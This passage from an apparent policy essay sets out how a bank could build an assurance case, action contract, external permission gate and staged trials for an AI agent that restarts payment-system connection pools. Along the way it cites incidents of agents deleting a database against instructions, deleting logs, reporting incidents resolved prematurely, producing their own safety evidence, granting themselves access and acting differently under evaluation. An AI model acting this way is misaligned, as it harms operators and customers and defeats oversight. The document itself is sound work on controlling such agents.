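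Supporters of agent-specific duties can answer that ordinary change control depends on someone knowing what a change is before testing it. An agent may devise a new sequence of commands during an incident that earlier tests did not cover. Its behaviour may also change when a supplier updates the model, even if the bank has changed nothing. Because supervisors mostly assess firms one at a time, they may not notice that several banks rely on the same model and could make the same mistake at the same time.

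The practical objection to agent-specific duties is that no test is yet good enough to put into law. Benchmark scores do not reliably predict performance in live services, and only one system in the audit by Zhao and colleagues had a controlled comparison in production. A legal pass mark based on today's benchmarks could give operators false confidence and would soon be out of date.

A better rule would depend on what a program has the authority to do instead of the technology it uses. Regulators could require firms to list every program that can change an important service without a new human decision, state what limits each program's actions and demonstrate that staff can stop it. Cloudflare's clean-up job and an L4 agent would both be on the list. In the UK, firms could add the list to the self-assessments they already keep, so regulators could ask for it without first defining an AI agent.

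## Building the case for letting an agent act

A list of the programs that can change an important service would show a regulator which limits a bank has set, but not whether they are good enough. To argue that they are, the bank can write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, an international standard, requires such a case to have a top-level claim, a systematic argument for it, and the evidence and explicit assumptions behind the argument. The standard sets requirements for the structure of a case but not for the quality of its contents, so a case can comply and still be unconvincing.

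Suppose a bank runs its payment-authorisation service as ten identical copies, which together handle 100 card payments a second. Each copy keeps a pool of open connections to the ledger database and reuses them, because opening a new one for every payment would be slow. A bug sometimes stops the software from returning connections to the pool. When the pool runs short, payments on that copy wait, and half of them time out. Restarting the pool opens new connections, which fixes the problem until the bug uses them up again. Engineers do this by hand about twice a week, and the bank wants an operations agent to do it instead.

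### The claim and its support

According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a top-level claim should name the versions of the system and model, the tools, the operating conditions, the authority and the acceptable risk. The bank's first attempt might read:

*Version 4 of the agent, with its present model and tools, may restart the ledger pool on one copy of the authorisation service without a new approval, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 restarts will be harmful.*

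The bank also has to define "harmful". Here it means that the copy does not take payments again after the restart, or that any payment is lost or charged twice. Four smaller claims support the main one:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent restarts a pool only when that is the right repair | Past incidents, shadow mode and supervised restarts | Future faults resemble past ones |
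| The agent can change nothing else | Permission records and tests with forbidden commands | No other route to the service exists |
| A bad restart affects only one copy | Drills in which engineers make restarts fail | The other nine copies can carry the traffic |
| Staff can stop the agent within a minute | Timed drills | The stop command works when the service does not |

If the first claim turns out to be wrong, the other three should keep the damage small.

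The agent must not produce the evidence about itself. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through part of a safety case for an agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case lists defeaters, or reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. One defeater is that the agent wrote tests that are used as evidence for a safety claim. The remedy is to keep a register of everything the agent wrote that feeds into the case, check each item independently, and put the case and its review outside the agent's permissions. The bank should therefore count lost payments from the card network's records, not from the agent's incident reports.

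### The action contract

Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent's first action be frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. Restarting a pool is not on that list, but it can interrupt a transaction.

Official advice is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote together, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A cautious reader would take that to exclude anything in a payment service. The bank's only answer is to make the action so limited that it counts as low-risk, and it does this in an action contract:

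| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted target | The ledger pool on one copy, named by its exact identifier |
| Precondition | The pool has been over 90% busy for two minutes, the database and the other nine copies are healthy, and no reading is more than 30 seconds old |
| Limit on frequency | One restart per copy in 24 hours and three a day in all, after which an engineer takes over |
| Preview | A list of payments in progress and the load the other copies would have to carry |
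| Approval rule | An engineer approves each restart until the agent earns L4 authority |
| Success check | A test payment succeeds within a minute, and the pool is still under 70% busy an hour later |
| Rollback | Send the copy's traffic to the other nine and call an engineer |
| Stop command | Any duty engineer can cancel the agent's write access from outside the main cloud region |

Nobody can undo a restart, so the rollback row covers how to limit the damage instead. The restart first stops new payments from entering the copy and gives those in progress five seconds to finish. At ten payments a second, each taking two seconds, about 20 payments are normally in progress.

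An example in Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, a guide to its Azure SRE Agent, shows why the contract needs a frequency limit and a long success check. A program's memory use has climbed for two hours. Because a restart resolved a similar incident before, the agent restarts the program again and reports the incident resolved when memory use falls to 42%. As in the payment incident, the cause may remain, and repeated restarts could hide it for months.

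An ordinary program, which the bank calls the gate, checks each request against the contract. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes three answers: allow, require review or deny. The gate would deny a request to restart a different pool. If the readings conflicted, it would send the request to an engineer. If the agent fetches new readings and tries again, the gate rechecks every term, because another term may have failed in the meantime. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) adds the option of simulating an action first, and a record of what the agent assumed when it decided. That record would help engineers tell a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad data.

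### Permissions outside the model

A rule in the agent's prompt does not limit what the agent can do. Lemkin said Replit's agent deleted his database after he had told it to make no further changes. The gate therefore has to be separate from the model, and it alone should hold the credential that can restart a pool. The agent can only send the gate a request such as "restart the ledger pool on copy 7", so text planted in a log cannot make the agent reveal a credential it does not have.

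The agent reads under its own identity, and the gate writes under a different one. Yang and colleagues separate the roles further, with a planning agent that cannot run commands and a separate agent that makes changes, which can have a read-only agent recheck the system just before it acts. The Australian Signals Directorate advises checking permissions at every request, because an approval that was correct at start-up may be out of date by the time the agent uses it. It also advises denying agents write access to logs. In one of its scenarios, someone asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

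A commercial agent's default settings may not match the contract. Microsoft's *Run modes* explains that permissions determine what the Azure agent can access, while its run mode determines whether it needs approval before acting. The agent-wide setting requires approval by default, but each incident response plan lets the agent act without it by default, even though Microsoft recommends requiring approval for production incidents. The approval step also covers only infrastructure commands, so the agent may send an email without asking.

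An agent with a broad role on a group of resources can manage everything in the group, so Microsoft advises starting with a single resource. Microsoft's list of commands that the agent can run includes one that assigns roles. The bank has to withhold permission for that command, or the agent could grant itself or another program more access. Microsoft also lets an agent with only read access borrow an administrator's permissions for a task if the administrator agrees. A tired engineer could agree at 3 a.m. and give the agent write access, so the bank's case has to cover borrowed permissions too.

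The Azure agent refuses commands that delete or remove resources. This helps, but a program can also destroy data by overwriting it or shortening its retention period. At PocketOS, one credential could reach both the live database and its backups. The bank should keep its backups in a separate account that neither of the agent's identities can open, since restarting a pool never requires access to them.

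### From replay to canary

Zhao and colleagues arrange evaluations as a ladder and add a rule that no claim may go beyond the highest rung tested. With a supervised stage before the canary, the bank's ladder has five steps:

| Step | What the bank measures | What allows promotion | What remains unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Right, wrong and withheld proposals on past incidents | No harmful proposals, and better results than a simple rule | What happens after a restart |
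| Sandbox | Recovery, lost payments and blocked commands | Every contract term works when engineers break something | Behaviour under natural faults and real load |
| Shadow mode | Proposals during live incidents | Independent reviewers find no harmful proposal | The effects of acting on the proposals |
| Supervised action | Outcomes, rejections and rollbacks | Enough restarts with no harmful result or proposal | Safety without a reviewer |
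| Canary | Failed payments after restarts the agent makes alone | Results at least as good as engineers' | Rare faults, and faults in several copies at once |

Suppose the bank replays 400 past slowdowns, of which 60 called for a restart. An agent that proposes a restart in 30 of those 60, and in none of the other cases, makes no harmful proposals but leaves the other 30 restarts to engineers. Zhao and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report how many cases were eligible and how many the agent attempted. The bank should also test a fixed rule, such as restarting a pool whenever it is full and the database is healthy. If the rule handles 58 of the 60 correctly, the bank has little reason to use an agent.

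In a sandbox, engineers can run thousands of restarts, delay the telemetry and put false text in the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents based on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so the results may still overstate how well the agent will perform in operation.

Shadow mode avoids artificial faults, but nobody carries out the agent's proposals, so their results can't be observed. Once an engineer repairs the service, the agent's later proposals respond to that repair rather than the one it proposed.

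During supervised action, the bank must count a harmful proposal against the agent even if an engineer rejected it, because nobody will be there to reject it at the next step. Malik allows promotion only after the agent's success rate, repair time, unnecessary actions, rollbacks and human overrides have all stayed within set thresholds for a minimum period. Malik does not publish the thresholds, which another operator would need most.

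The bank would learn very slowly from a canary that gave the agent L4 authority over one copy out of ten, because one copy needs a restart only about once every five weeks. It could instead set the gate to select at random whether the agent acts alone or an engineer approves the restart. That would give about 52 unsupervised restarts a year and, as with Narya's experiments, a fair comparison between unsupervised and approved restarts. The contract would still allow only one copy to restart at a time.

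### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose each restart has the same probability *p* of doing harm, independently of the others. The probability of *n* restarts without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record that long would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

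To support the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 restarts cause harm, the bank needs about 3,000 restarts without harm. At two a week, that takes nearly 29 years, and one harmful restart would raise the number needed to about 4,750. The bank could run 3,000 restarts in the sandbox in a few days, but they would support only a claim about the sandbox.

Microsoft advises customers to observe its agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then let it act alone on the patterns they consistently approve. The bank would see about eight restarts in four weeks. The approximation is poor for so few restarts, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 31%. The bank could learn which proposals its engineers approve in that time, but it would need far longer to learn how often an approved restart does harm.

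Even 3,000 restarts may be worth much less than 3,000 independent trials. If one faulty release causes 30 restarts, the agent faces nearly the same decision 30 times. A rough correction from survey statistics is

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)·ρ)

where *m* is the number of restarts in each group and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With 100 releases, 30 restarts each and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 restarts are worth about 194 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. The bank has to assume a value for ρ, because it cannot estimate one from a record with no failures.

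An average can also hide the conditions in which harm is most likely. If 2% of restarts happen on payday evenings, a record of 3,000 restarts without harm includes only 60 from those evenings, and the upper bound on the rate of harm for a payday evening restart is about 5%.

Different kinds of evidence can also fail together. If replay, shadow mode and the supervised stage all rely on the same measurement of how busy a pool is, and that measurement is wrong, all three can support the same mistaken conclusion. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) allows no transfer of evidence between deployments. On that view, a supplier's 50,000 clean restarts at other banks may be a good reason to try the agent, but they do not count towards this bank's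 3,000.

The bank therefore has to weaken its claim about frequency and rely more on limiting the damage. It could claim that fewer than 1 in 50 restarts will be harmful and that no harmful restart will make more than 600 payments fail. To support the claim about frequency, it needs 150 independent clean restarts, which would take about 17 months. If restarts come in groups of three with ρ = 0.5, it needs 300, which would take nearly three years. The copy takes ten payments a second, so the 600-payment limit assumes that the gate diverts the copy's traffic within a minute.

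This weaker claim could be enough. If an engineer takes five minutes to respond to a short pool, and five payments time out each second, the bank loses 1,500 payments per incident, or 156,000 a year. At the 1-in-50 limit, the agent would cause about two bad restarts a year, which would lose about 1,200 payments. But if each bad restart stopped the whole service for an hour, two a year would lose 720,000, and the bank would be better off without the agent. Most of the testing should therefore go into the limit of 600 lost payments per bad restart, which engineers can check by making restarts fail on purpose.

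### When the agent loses its authority

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system and a process of change that people manage. An agent may satisfy neither assumption, so its case should list the events that would invalidate it. The bank withdraws L4 authority when any of these changes:

| What changed | Example | Minimum retest |
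|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces the model behind the same name | Replay, sandbox and shadow mode, then a new canary |
| Tool | A new restart command treats a blank name as every pool | Sandbox, including blank and wrong names |
| Data source | A collector starts counting idle connections as busy | Replay with the new data, then shadow mode |
| System | The bank cuts the service from ten copies to four | Capacity tests and new limits, then a canary |

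With four copies, each takes 25 payments a second, so a bad restart could make 1,500 payments fail in a minute instead of 600, even though the agent would not have changed.

Software can detect some changes. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a policy engine outside the model that rejects an agent before it starts any task if the hash of its definition has changed. A hash of the bank's own files would not reveal that a provider had altered a hosted model, so the bank needs a contract that fixes the model version or requires notice of changes. *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, a policy document from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, also calls for monitoring changes to constraints and authorisations. This would detect a broader role that an administrator gave the agent during an emergency and forgot to remove.

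After release, Zhao and colleagues would monitor how often the agent declines to act, how often people overrule it, how often it needs a rollback, what its investigations cost and which incidents fall outside its limits. These numbers need interpretation. If the agent declines less often, it may have improved or become overconfident. More frequent restarts may mean the leak is getting worse, even if every restart passes its check.

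Malik's system can demote agents for a single category of incident, or return all of them to giving advice when failures rise generally. The bank could go back to supervised action after two failed success checks in a month. A duplicate charge should end the agent's write access at once, because it would mean the bank had misunderstood how a restart affects payments. To regain authority, the agent has to climb the ladder again, with a new count of clean restarts.

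### Objections

If an engineer takes five minutes to approve the agent's proposal, it makes little difference that the agent found the problem in ten seconds. The bank can recover most of those five minutes with a fixed rule that moves traffic off a slow copy while the engineer reads the proposal. This rule would also remove most of the agent's advantage in the calculation above, so the bank should try it before granting L4 authority. The rule stops helping when several copies run short together and the rest have no room for their traffic. That is when the most payments fail during the wait, but under the contract the agent still cannot act alone, because the other copies are no longer healthy.

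Engineers may also approve proposals by habit. After a hundred correct proposals, few people would study the next one closely, and nobody has yet measured how often on-call engineers catch a wrong one. The gate can check everything that software can check, such as the target and the age of the data, so that the engineer only has to decide whether a leak or something else is filling the pool. The bank still cannot assume that a reviewer will stop a bad restart, so the 600-payment limit has to hold even if the reviewer approves it.

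The objection that some actions cannot be rolled back is harder to answer. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), in August 2026 an AI assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. Even the guarantee behind STRATUS assumes that undo works exactly. The best reply is to leave irreversible actions out of the contract and to rely on each payment's unique identifier to prevent duplicate charges. Some effects still cannot be undone, such as a customer leaving without their shopping because their card failed at the till.

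Finally, trials can miss rare failures, as Microsoft's staged release missed the defect in its email gateways. The contract lowers this risk by keeping the agent out of unfamiliar situations, and the limit on damage applies even if nobody foresaw why a restart might fail. But that limit depends on the gate working and the other nine copies having spare capacity. A network fault between the gate and the copies could undermine both at once, and the bank would then need staff who can switch payments to a separate backup without the agent or the gate.
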